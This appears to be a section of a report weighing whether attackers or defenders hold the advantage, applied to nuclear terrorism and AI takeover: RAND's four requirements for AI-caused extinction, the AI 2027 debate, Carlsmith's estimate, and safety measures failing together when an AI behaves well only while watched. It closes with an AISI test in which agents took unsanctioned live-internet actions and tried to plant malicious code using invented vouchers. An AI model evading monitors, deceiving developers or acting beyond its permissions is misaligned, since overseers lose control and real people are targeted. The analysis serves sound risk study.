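The seven phases also describe only one kind of intrusion, in which somebody outside the network sends in a harmful file, usually to spy. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password doesn't need a hidden program or an exploit, and a dishonest employee is inside from the start. *The Myth of the Adversary Advantage*, in which the security company Dragos defends the same general position, lists tricking users and reusing captured passwords as the typical ways in, with exploits used only occasionally. Many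 real attacks therefore have fewer than seven stages.

### The attacker's dilemma

An intruder also becomes easier to notice as the intrusion spreads, as Bejtlich pointed out in describing the intruder's dilemma. Each additional computer the intruder takes over is another place where somebody might see something wrong. If each computer gives the defender an independent 5% chance of noticing, the defender has a 64% chance of noticing an intruder on twenty computers and a 92% chance with fifty. The same formula favours the attacker when there are many routes, but here the defender has many chances.

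Bianco (2022), in *Five Lies & a Truth*, used the name "attacker's dilemma" for the same idea and disputed other assumptions behind the old maxim. Defenders can lie to intruders and lay traps for them. An unknown exploit gives an intruder only a foothold, and the defender can still look for suspicious behaviour afterwards. Bianco partly accepted the complaint that defenders must be on duty day and night, but thought automation could deal with the worst of it.

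Zeltser's *Transform the Defender's Dilemma into the Defender's Advantage* quotes a point Bianco added later, that attackers usually have imperfect knowledge of the network they are in. Dragos calls this the defender's "home field" advantage. Intruders have to explore a network that the defenders designed, and the defenders can design it so that anyone moving through it has to pass a few closely monitored points.

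But having many chances to detect an intruder doesn't guarantee that anyone will. Bejtlich warned that security teams often can't see what is happening on a company's computers, because other departments own them. Dragos adds that detection has to come before the final stage, when the intruder steals data or does damage. If the defender can't see the first two of the seven phases, and an alarm in the last comes too late, only four phases remain in which to stop the intruder. An intruder with a 70% chance of getting through each of those four succeeds 24% of the time, about three times as often as with seven. Much therefore depends on dwell time, the time an intruder spends inside before anyone notices.

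Defenders also miss chances to stop attacks. Dragos discusses the flaws behind the Conficker worm and the WannaCry ransomware, which it ranks among the most damaging in recent history. In both cases a patch was available before the attacks became widespread, and the vulnerable services should never have been open to the internet. Dragos rightly takes this as evidence that good design can stop even a very powerful exploit, but many organisations had at least two ways to prevent these attacks and used neither. Stopping one attempt may not end the attack either. Zeltser notes that an attacker who fails at one step has to adjust tactics, which implies that the attacker may try again.

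### What an AI would need to cause human extinction

RAND, an American policy research organisation, applied similar reasoning to human extinction from AI in 2025. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove their hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, summarised the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

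They first considered nuclear war. An AI might influence the use of nuclear weapons if a government gave it a part in launch decisions, if it deceived the people making them, or if it broke into the control systems. Even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, the team expected some people to survive. Humans are too numerous and spread out for the explosions to reach them all, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

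The team found a pandemic harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But they also thought somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone. An AI would have to acquire, design, process, weaponise and deploy the pathogens, which would require human helpers or capable robots. It would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team as concluding that they could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but "cannot rule out the possibility".

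The third method was to heat the planet with greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons, less than the mass of plastic produced in a year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. An AI would have to organise chemical production on a huge scale and conceal both the production and its purpose. The team accepted this as a true extinction threat that might disprove their hypothesis, although they couldn't say what AI would contribute to it.

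Taking the scenarios together, the team listed four things that an AI would need:

- The objective of causing extinction.
- Control of the physical systems that create the threat.
- The ability to persuade or deceive people, and to hide what it was doing.
- The ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

Vermeer wrote that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. The last is a large obstacle now, because a pandemic that killed most people would almost certainly also shut down the infrastructure that AI runs on.

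Vermeer conceded that somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. Developers were already trying to make AI more autonomous, and had seen it scheme and deceive. The report also acknowledges that a capable attacker might combine methods. For instance, a pathogen would not have to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear strikes on the surviving population centres followed. This concession is significant because the team examined the methods one at a time, and a stage that is nearly impossible for one method alone may be much easier when methods are combined.

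Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) has a similar list for loss of control in general. AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. These obstacles could be temporary, unlike the planet's size, which will always make isolated communities hard to reach. A missing ability is an obstacle only until an AI acquires it, and developers are working hard to make AI better at planning.

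RAND's results also apply only partly to takeover, which requires less than extinction in some ways and more in others. An AI could control humanity's most important decisions without finding every isolated community. Threatening to use nuclear weapons might be more useful to it than using them, and it could keep people alive to run the power stations. But those people could resist, so the AI would need a lasting way to stop them from retaking control, which a study of extinction need not cover. Of RAND's four requirements, deception and control of physical systems are the most likely to apply to takeover as well.

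### Adding stages after the AI

Most of the obstacles RAND described already exist. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, want society to build more of them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they proposed resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks from AI. By resilience they mean a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

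*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains the idea further by comparing it with nonproliferation, the policy of keeping dangerous AI models out of most people's hands. Nonproliferation guards a single stage, access to the model. It worked reasonably well for nuclear weapons because they require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. If somebody found a much cheaper way to train a powerful model, a society that relied on restricting access would have little else to protect it.

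Kapoor and Narayanan therefore concentrate on what an attacker must still do after getting help from an AI. They regard the practical work as the hard part of a biological attack. The attacker has to buy materials, get access to specialised equipment, and have skills people normally learn by experience. Governments can make this harder by screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking access to dangerous materials. They can also pay trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find the gaps before an attacker does.

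They also point to computer security, where for years anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders gained from these tools because they had better access to the systems they were testing, and governments did not need to restrict the tools. Project Glasswing supports this argument only in part, because volunteer maintainers could not repair flaws nearly as fast as defenders found them.

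Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition may be rough. They expect AI to change the economy slowly because companies take time to adopt it, but attackers don't have to wait for companies. When the first internet worms appeared, attackers had such an advantage that fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. Resilience also requires new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan have a low opinion of the US government's ability to provide these. So the argument that an attacker must get through every stage relies partly on stages that don't exist yet, such as screening programmes that nobody has funded.

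Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, apply the same outlook to more powerful systems. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They recommend a "broad portfolio of defenses" that includes alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and resilience, which they describe as the most neglected part. They think the slowest stage comes after an AI becomes capable of something, when people and organisations still have to change before it has much effect. They also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve, so they do not treat this barrier as permanent.

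Much of the case for resilience concerns people who misuse AI, but some of the same measures would obstruct an AI acting on its own. A laboratory that screens its orders will be as much of an obstacle to an AI trying to obtain a pathogen as to a human terrorist. Screening does not prevent the gradual shift that Sotala described, in which organisations hand over control willingly, because there is no attack to interrupt. Slow institutions might delay that shift by handing over fewer tasks each year, but the delay protects people only if they use it to decide what to keep under their own control.

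### When defenders have better tools too

In July 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied more directly to a takeover scenario, "AI 2027", by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others. In its worse ending, an AI system named Consensus-1 gains control of the world and in 2030 secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons. It then triggers the weapons with a chemical spray, killing most people within hours, and drones kill the few survivors. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) republished Buterin's essay and answered it point by point.

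Buterin concentrated on the scenario's final attack and did not dispute the earlier parts, such as the speed of AI progress. In the scenario, the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's defences hardly change, even though there are cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argued that people with such technology would also have much better protection against disease. Cleaner indoor air might reduce transmission by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of three, and stronger immune systems by a factor of one and a half. If these effects multiply, transmission falls eighteenfold. A patient who would normally infect fifteen others would then infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out. Sensors that recognise unfamiliar viruses in the environment would also make it difficult to infect the world in secret.

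These defences can work on a large scale only if Consensus-1 does not control all the local authorities responsible for physical security, cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and does not influence public opinion so strongly that nobody wants to prepare. Buterin thought the first condition might or might not hold.

Buterin was more optimistic about defending against hacking than most security experts. He expected AI to help developers find nearly all the flaws in critical software before releasing it. To counter persuasion, he wanted people to have AI advisers loyal to them, which could help them recognise manipulation even if the advisers were somewhat less capable than the manipulating AI. If time was short, he thought it would be enough at first for politicians, officials and key company staff to have them.

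This means the defence also depends on several conditions all holding. If each of the three had an independent 70% chance of holding, all three would hold only about 34% of the time. However, Buterin did not require a complete defence, because an AI already in a strong position might not want to risk it on an attack that was likely to fail, even partly.

Buterin admitted that a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous, and that the disease defences would not stop other weapons, such as mosquito-sized drones. Many of the proposals might be unrealistic to deploy within a few years, and the argument is stronger if superhuman AI arrives later.

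Kokotajlo agreed that careful preparation could defeat any particular strategy, including a biological attack, and that a real takeover attempt would probably be messier than the one in the scenario. The disagreement was about who would prepare. By that point in the scenario, all of the most capable AI systems are working towards the takeover, and people depend on them to invent new defences. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski pointed out that the systems could fail to produce any technology that would stop them, or produce a poor version.

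Another researcher, Tom Davidson, replied that this would be risky for the AI. If human experts thought of an important defence that the AI had failed to suggest, its developers might become suspicious and retrain it. Kokotajlo doubted that the developers would ever agree on what the omission meant. OpenAI, for example, could do more to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, but people don't agree that its failure to do so proves bad intentions.

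They also disagreed about how far behind a friendly AI could be. Kokotajlo thought a friendly AI six months behind the leader would probably lose. Davidson thought six months was acceptable, because building the physical infrastructure for a takeover would take years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, questioned whether people would build the defences at all. Yudkowsky asked why, if defensive AI normally keeps up with harmful AI, nobody had already built one to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. The lack of such an AI is good evidence that useful defences don't appear automatically, though it doesn't show that they would fail if built.

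Having several companies at the frontier would help only if at least one of their AI systems took humanity's side. The researcher Lukas Finnveden warned that the systems might all have harmful goals and agree to divide the gains from a takeover. Davidson answered that any one of them could instead make a deal with humans and report the others. Each AI system added to a conspiracy is another that has to keep the secret, just as Bejtlich's intruder has more to hide as an intrusion grows.

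## Whether the odds at each stage can be multiplied

To get a number from the argument that an attacker must get through every stage, somebody has to estimate the odds at each stage and multiply them. Specialists in nuclear terrorism did this in the 2000s, and their answers differed by a factor of many millions. No such attack had ever happened, so they couldn't check their answers against real cases. Estimates of the odds of AI takeover have the same problem.

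### Twenty obstacles to a terrorist bomb

Michael Levi's book *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007) applied the attacker's dilemma to terrorists. A group has to obtain a nuclear weapon, or obtain the material and build one, then take it to the target and set it off. According to Potter's review, *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, Levi gave priority to securing uranium and plutonium, since every route needs one or the other, but argued that weak defences at the other stages together give more protection than people expect.

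Levi used the cocaine trade to show how leaky borders might still deter nuclear terrorists. By US estimates, a shipment leaving South America for the United States in 2004 had a 35–70% chance of arriving. A smuggler who sends many loads can accept those odds, but a group with enough uranium for only one bomb might not, especially since many terrorist organisations, including al-Qaeda, seem to avoid operations that are likely to fail. Potter found this persuasive, but added that things also go wrong for the governments trying to stop the terrorists.

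The political scientist John Mueller took the same reasoning much further in *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*. He described the route to a terrorist nuclear attack that most experts consider most likely. The terrorists bribe insiders to steal highly enriched uranium, carry it across borders, and set up a machine shop. They recruit skilled people who will keep the secret for months, then smuggle a bomb weighing a ton or more into the target country. Mueller divided this route into 20 obstacles and first assumed a 50% chance of overcoming each, which he considered heavily biased in the terrorists' favour. Even then, a group's chance of success would be less than one in a million. With a one in three chance at each obstacle, it would be less than one in three billion. Mueller expected terrorists who thought the task through to reach a similar conclusion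 and give up.

In 2004, Graham Allison of Harvard University estimated that a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years was more likely than not. *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* (Allison, 2009) answers that Mueller "misunderstands probabilistic risk assessment", the method engineers use to estimate the chance of a reactor accident. Allison argued that a group would have to complete some of the 20 steps before it could try to get any material, so any group making an attempt has already completed them and their probability is 100%. He considered other steps unnecessary, such as having a skilled team waiting in the target country. He also disputed Mueller's assumption that somebody would notice the theft, citing 18 documented cases in which nobody had reported the seized material missing.

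These objections are fair, but even if they removed half of the obstacles, a 50% chance at each of the other ten would still give odds of only about one in a thousand. The early steps also still matter in a forecast for a whole decade, which has to account for groups that fail at those steps and never make an attempt.

Allison also cited a model that gave a much higher figure, published before Mueller's calculation. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, considered four ways to get a bomb or its material:

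| Way of getting a bomb or material | Chance that a group tries this way | Chance that it works | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft by insiders | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Supply by a government | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The contributions add up to a 20% chance of getting the material. Bunn gave the group a 40% chance of turning it into a working bomb and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it. Multiplying the three figures gives a 5.6% chance of success per attempt. If two capable groups each have a 30% chance of making an attempt in any year, the chance of an attack is 3.4% a year and 29% over a decade.

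Bunn and Mueller both multiplied the odds at each stage, but Bunn's chance per attempt is almost 60,000 times Mueller's more generous estimate. One reason is that Mueller divided the plot into many more steps. To reach Bunn's 5.6%, a group would need an 87% chance at each of Mueller's 20 obstacles. Describing a task in more detail doesn't make it harder, so the chance at each small step has to be higher than the chance for the whole task. If building the bomb consisted of five equally hard jobs, Bunn's 40% would imply an 83% chance at each. Someone who thought it generous to allow 50% for each job would reduce the 40% to 3% without any new evidence that the bomb is harder to build.

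Bunn offered the figures as one plausible set and invited readers to substitute their own. Halving the chances of acquiring the material and of building the bomb would reduce the estimated probability for a decade to 8%. The evidence for some of the inputs was very thin. None of the known black-market cases seemed to involve a real buyer, which suggests that such deals are hard to make. But Bunn pointed out that competent thieves with real buyers may go undetected.

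### Two decades without an attack

No terrorist group has set off a nuclear bomb. In a later chapter for the Cato Institute, Mueller cited this against Allison, who had also warned in 1995 of nuclear terrorism before the end of the 1990s. In *Nuclear Terrorism*, Allison (2018) admitted losing several bets of $51 against $49 that there would be an attack by the end of 2014. But a coin with a 51% chance of heads will often land tails, and Allison stood by the original estimate. Allison then put the chance of an attack by the end of 2024 at 51% or higher, and none occurred.

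The lack of an attack since 2004 is only moderate evidence for Mueller's side. Someone who in 2004 thought the chance per decade was equally likely to be Allison's 51% or practically zero should have given the near-zero figure a 67% probability after one decade without an attack, and 81% after two. With Bunn's 29% in place of Allison's figure, two decades without an attack would raise it only to 66%. The record barely helps in choosing between a one-in-a-million and a one-in-a-thousand chance that an attempt succeeds. At Bunn's rate there would have been about twelve attempts in twenty years, and even at one in a thousand there would be a 99% chance that all twelve failed.

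Allison's 2004 estimate also assumed that governments would do no more than they were already doing. Governments and their partners then removed all weapons-usable material from over a dozen countries, shut down or converted more than 50 research reactors, and captured or killed most of al-Qaeda's leaders. The absence of an attack is therefore weak evidence, since Allison could say that these measures had reduced the risk and Mueller could say that the risk had always been tiny. The absence of an AI takeover is even weaker evidence, because most of the argument concerns systems more capable than those in use.

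Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, found estimates of the annual chance of nuclear terrorism ranging from one in three billion to more than one in two. Part of that range comes from a mix-up of units, since Mueller's figure was per attempt and Allison's was per decade. A 50% chance per decade is about 7% a year. The remaining gap is enormous, and Downes and Hobbs concluded that there is too little data for any such number to mean much. They thought models were more useful for showing where people disagree.

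They also criticised how analysts had built the models. Multiplying the odds requires the chance of each step given that all the earlier ones have succeeded. To estimate that chance, experts have to guess how terrorists would behave at that point, which is one of the things the model should help them learn. The models also treat all groups alike, although al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which both tried to get nuclear material, had little in common. Bunn's formulas allow the odds to differ between groups, but the numerical example uses the same odds for every group for simplicity.

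### What passing a stage reveals

Assuming that all attackers are alike can change the answer a great deal. Suppose there are seven stages, and the defender knows only that the attacker is equally likely to be strong, with a 95% chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 30% chance. The average chance of passing a stage is 62.5%, and raising that to the seventh power gives about a 4% chance of passing them all. But a strong attacker has about a 70% chance of passing all seven stages and a weak one has almost none, so the actual chance is about 35%.

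The correct answer is about 35%. A strong attacker passes all seven stages 70% of the time, and a weak one almost never does (about once in 4,600 tries). Since the two are equally likely, the overall chance is about half of 70%. The first calculation was wrong because it applied 62.5% to every stage, when that figure is right only for the first. Most weak attackers fail early, so those who reach the later stages are mostly strong and more likely to pass.

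| Stage | Chance that an attacker who reaches it is strong | Chance of passing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 76% | 79% |
| 3 | 91% | 89% |
| 4 | 97% | 93% |
| 5 | 99% | 94% |
| 6 | 99.7% | 95% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 95% |

Multiplying the last column gives 35%, so multiplication works as long as each figure is conditional on the attacker having passed all the earlier stages. The attacker stays the same throughout, but the defender learns more about who it is as it passes each stage.

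Mueller's calculation is very sensitive to differences in capability between groups. Suppose that 95% of groups have a 50% chance at each of the 20 obstacles, as Mueller assumed, but 5% are exceptional and have a 90% chance. An exceptional group would succeed 12% of the time, so the overall chance would be about 0.6%, more than 6,000 times Mueller's figure of about one in a million. To keep the total near that figure, Mueller would have to be over 99.99% sure that no exceptional group was trying.

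Mueller had some reason to be confident, though probably not as confident as he was. Even Allison later wrote that organisational ability seemed to be the terrorists' main weakness, and that the planner of the 11 September 2001 attacks was one of very few with such skill. Strength at one stage also doesn't guarantee strength at the next. Aum Shinrikyo had a billion dollars and a chemical weapons factory, according to Allison's earlier article, but Downes and Hobbs note that it never obtained nuclear material.

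Uncertainty about the attacker's strength has the opposite effect when there are many routes. Say the attacker in the example could try ten routes of seven stages, each with a 35% chance of success. A strong attacker would almost certainly succeed on at least one route and a weak one would almost certainly fail on all ten, so the overall chance of success is about 50%. Treating the routes as independent would give 99%.

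Passing one stage can also make the next one harder. A group that steals uranium by force has shown that it is capable, but it has also alerted the authorities. Levi argued that better security where the material is stored would also make later defences more effective. If guards notice a theft and report it at once, the border police know what to search for. The chance of crossing the border after a successful theft could then be lower than the unconditional chance, and multiplying the unconditional figures would make the plot look easier than it is. Which effect is larger depends on whether the attacker can pass the early stages unnoticed.

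### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky turned these difficulties into a general warning about forecasts. His example was an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains that Silver had Trump passing six stages, from the crowded early campaign to the final contest for delegates, with at most a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%.

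Trump won the nomination. By late March 2016 he had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of passing the last two, while Silver's method gave 25%. Yudkowsky thought Silver had pictured the last stages as they looked the previous August, without imagining how strong a candidate would have to be to reach them. Using 62.5% at every stage is the same mistake.

Yudkowsky identified two more errors. People list stages that could be bypassed, much as Allison said of Mueller's waiting team. They also avoid extreme probabilities. Few people will say that a stage is 98% likely to go well, so an author who lists enough stages can make almost anything look improbable. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never used this style of reasoning and advised others not to use it.

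That advice goes too far. An event that requires several things can't be more likely than all of them happening together, and multiplying conditional probabilities is a correct way to find that chance. A forecaster who refuses to multiply is left with an overall impression, which may contain the same errors in a form that nobody can check. The programmer Jeff Kaufman disputed Yudkowsky's criticism, which used Kaufman's estimate of the chance that frozen bodies will one day be revived as its worst example. Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* quotes Yudkowsky's claim that even people who know to use conditional probabilities adjust them too little. If this is true, it is a reason to adjust them more, and people can argue about how much more at each stage.

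One surprising result also can't show that a forecast was wrong, as Allison said about the bets. *Multiple stage fallacy* accepts that Silver may have been right at the outset to think Trump was unlikely to win, and objects mainly to his odds for the last two stages. Correcting only those odds would have raised the forecast from 1.6% to 4.7%, so Trump's victory would still have been a surprise.

Listing ways for something to happen can also mislead. Someone who names ten independent possible causes of a disaster and gives each a modest 10% chance will arrive at a 65% chance that at least one occurs. Most of that 65% then comes from a reluctance to give any cause less than 10%.

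### Carlsmith's six conditions

The best-known calculation of this kind about AI is by Joseph Carlsmith. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2070 from six conditions, each given that the earlier ones hold:

| Condition | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their situation | 65% |
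| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in this way and cause great damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of all six conditions gives about 5%. The first five together are close to what this report means by AI takeover, and their product is also about 5%, because the sixth is nearly certain once the others hold.

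Carlsmith avoided the plain form of the error by making every estimate conditional. It is harder to judge whether the estimates are conditional enough, and Carlsmith later raised the total to more than 10%. Small changes to the estimates are enough to do this. With 55%, 75% and 55% as the third, fourth and fifth figures, for example, the product is 11%. Allison's point about completed steps also applies. Anyone who believes that the first two conditions already hold should count them as certain, and the product of Carlsmith's other four figures is about 10%.

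The fifth condition shows how hard it is to estimate a conditional probability. Estimating it means imagining a world in which AI systems have already sought power and done great damage. Developers had presumably tested these systems and failed to see the danger, which suggests that the systems are capable or the developers careless. Either would make the next stage easier for the AI. But people in that world have also had a severe warning, and may be ready to shut down systems they would have trusted a year earlier. Readers will put the figure well above 40% if they think mainly of the systems' ability, and below 40% if they think mainly of the warning.

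Carlsmith's list also doesn't cover every route. In the gradual shift that Sotala described, people could lose control without any AI seeking power, so a low probability for the third or fourth condition wouldn't rule out that outcome.

### One ability for many stages

The strong-or-weak example may fit AI better than it fits terrorists. Mueller's plot needs thieves, smugglers, machinists and physicists, and being good at finding one doesn't make a group good at finding the others. Many of the abilities listed as necessary for AI takeover are closely related. An AI that could plan far ahead and predict how people would react would probably be better at hiding its actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. It could also copy itself instead of recruiting specialists. If it got through three stages that depend on these related abilities, a fourth might add little protection.

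But an AI that can deceive its developers still needs computers, electricity and some way of acting in the physical world, and other people control most of these. Suppose that four of the seven stages depend on ability, with the same strong or weak attacker as before, and that each of the other three depends on a resource the attacker has a 50% chance of getting, regardless of its ability. The attacker then succeeds about 5% of the time, compared with 35% when every stage depended on ability. Even an attacker certain to pass the four ability stages would succeed only 12.5% of the time.

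How much this helps depends on whether the resources are separate from ability. An AI that is good enough at persuasion may get people to give it money, computers and access to laboratories. In that case the three stages depend on the same ability, and their odds rise together as the AI improves. Persuasion is less useful against some physical limits, such as the time it takes to build a factory, though the delay may not matter to an AI that can wait without being discovered.

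### Safety measures that fail together

Defences can also share weaknesses, even if nothing is known about the attacker. A store of uranium might be protected by a fence, an alarm and guards. Bunn noted that an insider may tell thieves how the security works and switch some of it off. One bribe could then defeat all three defences, so multiplying their separate chances of failure would greatly underestimate the risk.

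The philosopher Leonard Dung and the computer scientist Florian Mai raised this problem for AI in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025). No known technique guarantees that an AI system will do what people intend, so researchers increasingly recommend defence in depth, using several techniques in the hope that one will work where another fails. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven failure modes, conditions under which a technique may not keep a system safe, to see how far the techniques' weaknesses overlap. If all seven techniques failed under the same conditions, using them together would be no safer than using one.

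Even partial overlap between the layers' weaknesses reduces the protection. The 6% risk in the Swiss cheese example assumed that the four layers fail independently. Suppose instead that each layer still fails half the time overall, but there is a 20% chance of some condition that defeats every layer at once, and the layers fail independently otherwise. All four then fail together about 22% of the time. Adding a fifth layer with the same weakness lowers that only to 21%, whereas a fifth independent layer would have cut the original 6% to 3%. No number of extra layers can bring the risk below 20% while they all share that weakness.

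Several safety measures could fail together if an AI behaves well only while it believes people are watching. It could pass a safety test before release, earn good ratings from human judges in training and appear harmless to a monitor that reads its answers, because all three rely on its behaviour. Using one AI to supervise another may fail in a similar way if both have the same faults from the same training. A developer in a hurry might also skip several checks. Recording how often each measure fails on its own wouldn't reveal any of this. Researchers would have to test the measures together, against the same system, and count how often it gets past all of them.

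This affects which safety measures are worth having. Inspecting a model's internal workings might catch fewer problems than a good behavioural test, but still add more protection than a fourth such test for a developer who already has three, provided that a model that fools the tests doesn't also fool the inspection. Limits on what an AI can physically reach could help for the same reason, since they don't depend on judging its intentions correctly.

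Multiplying separate estimates is therefore reasonable when the stages require different resources and the defences fail for different reasons. Levi's barriers partly meet that standard. Bribing a guard at a storage site doesn't affect a radiation detector at a distant border, and neither has much to do with whether the group's engineers can build a bomb. Many of Mueller's 20 obstacles don't meet it, because recruiting loyal people, keeping them quiet and avoiding curious neighbours all depend on how disciplined the group is. For an AI, laboratories that screen orders for dangerous materials and engineers who control the power supply are reasonably separate obstacles, unless the same AI advises both.

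## What a failed or detected attempt costs

Each slogan depends on an assumption about failure. An attacker needs to be lucky only once if it can keep trying no matter how often it fails. Defenders need to catch the attacker only once if catching it ends the campaign. An attacker's chances therefore depend on whether a typical failure is like a burglar finding a door locked, after which he can try the next house, or like a burglar being arrested.

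### The price of failure

Suppose that each attempt has a chance s of succeeding. It also has a chance d of ending the whole campaign, because the defenders detect the attacker and stop it for good. In all other cases the attempt fails without serious consequences and the attacker tries again. Let P be the attacker's chance of succeeding eventually. An attacker who gets to try again is back where it started, with the same chance P, so

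P = s + (1 − s − d) × P

Solving this for P gives

P = s / (s + d)

If an attempt succeeds 1% of the time, the results are as follows.

| Chance per attempt that defenders end the campaign (d) | Chance of success within 100 attempts | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 61% | 91% |
| 1% | 43% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% | 17% |
| 19% | 5% | 5% |

The IRA's threat describes the top row, where the attacker loses nothing by failing and will eventually succeed. The attacker's dilemma describes the opposite extreme, where any failure ends the campaign, so the attacker gets only one try and P equals s.

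Most attackers are somewhere in between. In the earlier example, with seven stages and a 70% chance at each, one attempt succeeds about 8% of the time. If every failure ends the campaign, the attacker's overall chance is also 8%. That chance rises to 15% if half of the failures end the campaign, and to 47% if only one in ten does.

P depends only on the ratio of s to d. When both are 1%, halving the attacker's chance of success (s) lowers P from 50% to 33%, and so does doubling the chance of ending the campaign (d). But if d is zero, making attempts harder only delays the attacker's success.

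The formula assumes that s and d stay the same from one attempt to the next. But defenders may learn to recognise an attacker who reuses tools, as Hutchins and colleagues argued, and the attacker may also learn from its failures.

### What would end an AI's campaign

The effect of a failed attempt also depends on how much of the attacking side the defenders stop. After the Brighton bombing, police arrested Patrick Magee and the rest of an IRA unit. This ended the unit's campaign but only set back the IRA, which went on fighting for years. With AI, defenders might stop a single running copy of a model, every copy of that model, everything one developer is working on, or AI development in general.

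Several developers are building AI models, and each can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so even rare misbehaviour has many chances to occur. But a developer that catches one copy can shut down every other copy it controls, whereas arresting one burglar leaves all the others free.

The risk that one attempt leads to a shutdown of every copy could greatly reduce the chance that any copy succeeds. If a thousand copies of an AI each made one attempt with a 0.1% chance of success, and a failure affected only the copy that failed, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. If each attempt also had a 1% chance of making the developer shut down all the copies, that chance would fall to about 9%. The 9% figure assumes that the copies try one after another. If they all act at the same time, the shutdown may come too late.

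It also assumes that the developer shuts the model down. A developer has strong commercial reasons to correct the behaviour it noticed and carry on, which may leave the cause in place. A shutdown at one company also doesn't affect another company's models.

### How long intruders stay hidden

Ordinary cybercrime provides the best data on how quickly defenders notice an intruder. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the attacks that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated in 2025. Intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for cases in which North Koreans had got themselves hired as remote IT workers.

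About half of the victims (52%) discovered the intrusion themselves. Another 34% learned of it from outsiders, and the remaining 14% learned of it from the attackers, typically through a ransom demand.

These figures suggest that an attacker who acts quickly is unlikely to be discovered. If the chance of discovery were the same every day, a median of 14 days would mean a 29% chance of discovery in the first week, and a median of 122 days would mean 4%. The true chances are probably lower, because Mandiant could investigate only intrusions that had been discovered.

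Discovery doesn't always get rid of the intruder either. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that some groups install backdoors on routers and similar devices, and that these backdoors routinely survive a standard clean-up. One went unnoticed for nearly 400 days on average. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find the backdoor they can't tell how the intruder got in, and may not know which route to close.

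Criminal groups that specialise in getting into networks often pass their access to a partner, who does the damage. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A security team that deals with the first intruder an hour after the alarm may find a different one already inside.

### The AISI incident

Two incidents in July 2026 showed what detection looks like when the intruder is an AI. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what new models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents, systems that work through long tasks on their own, had to solve a hacking challenge on a cyber range. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous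 activity.

In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. All the serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

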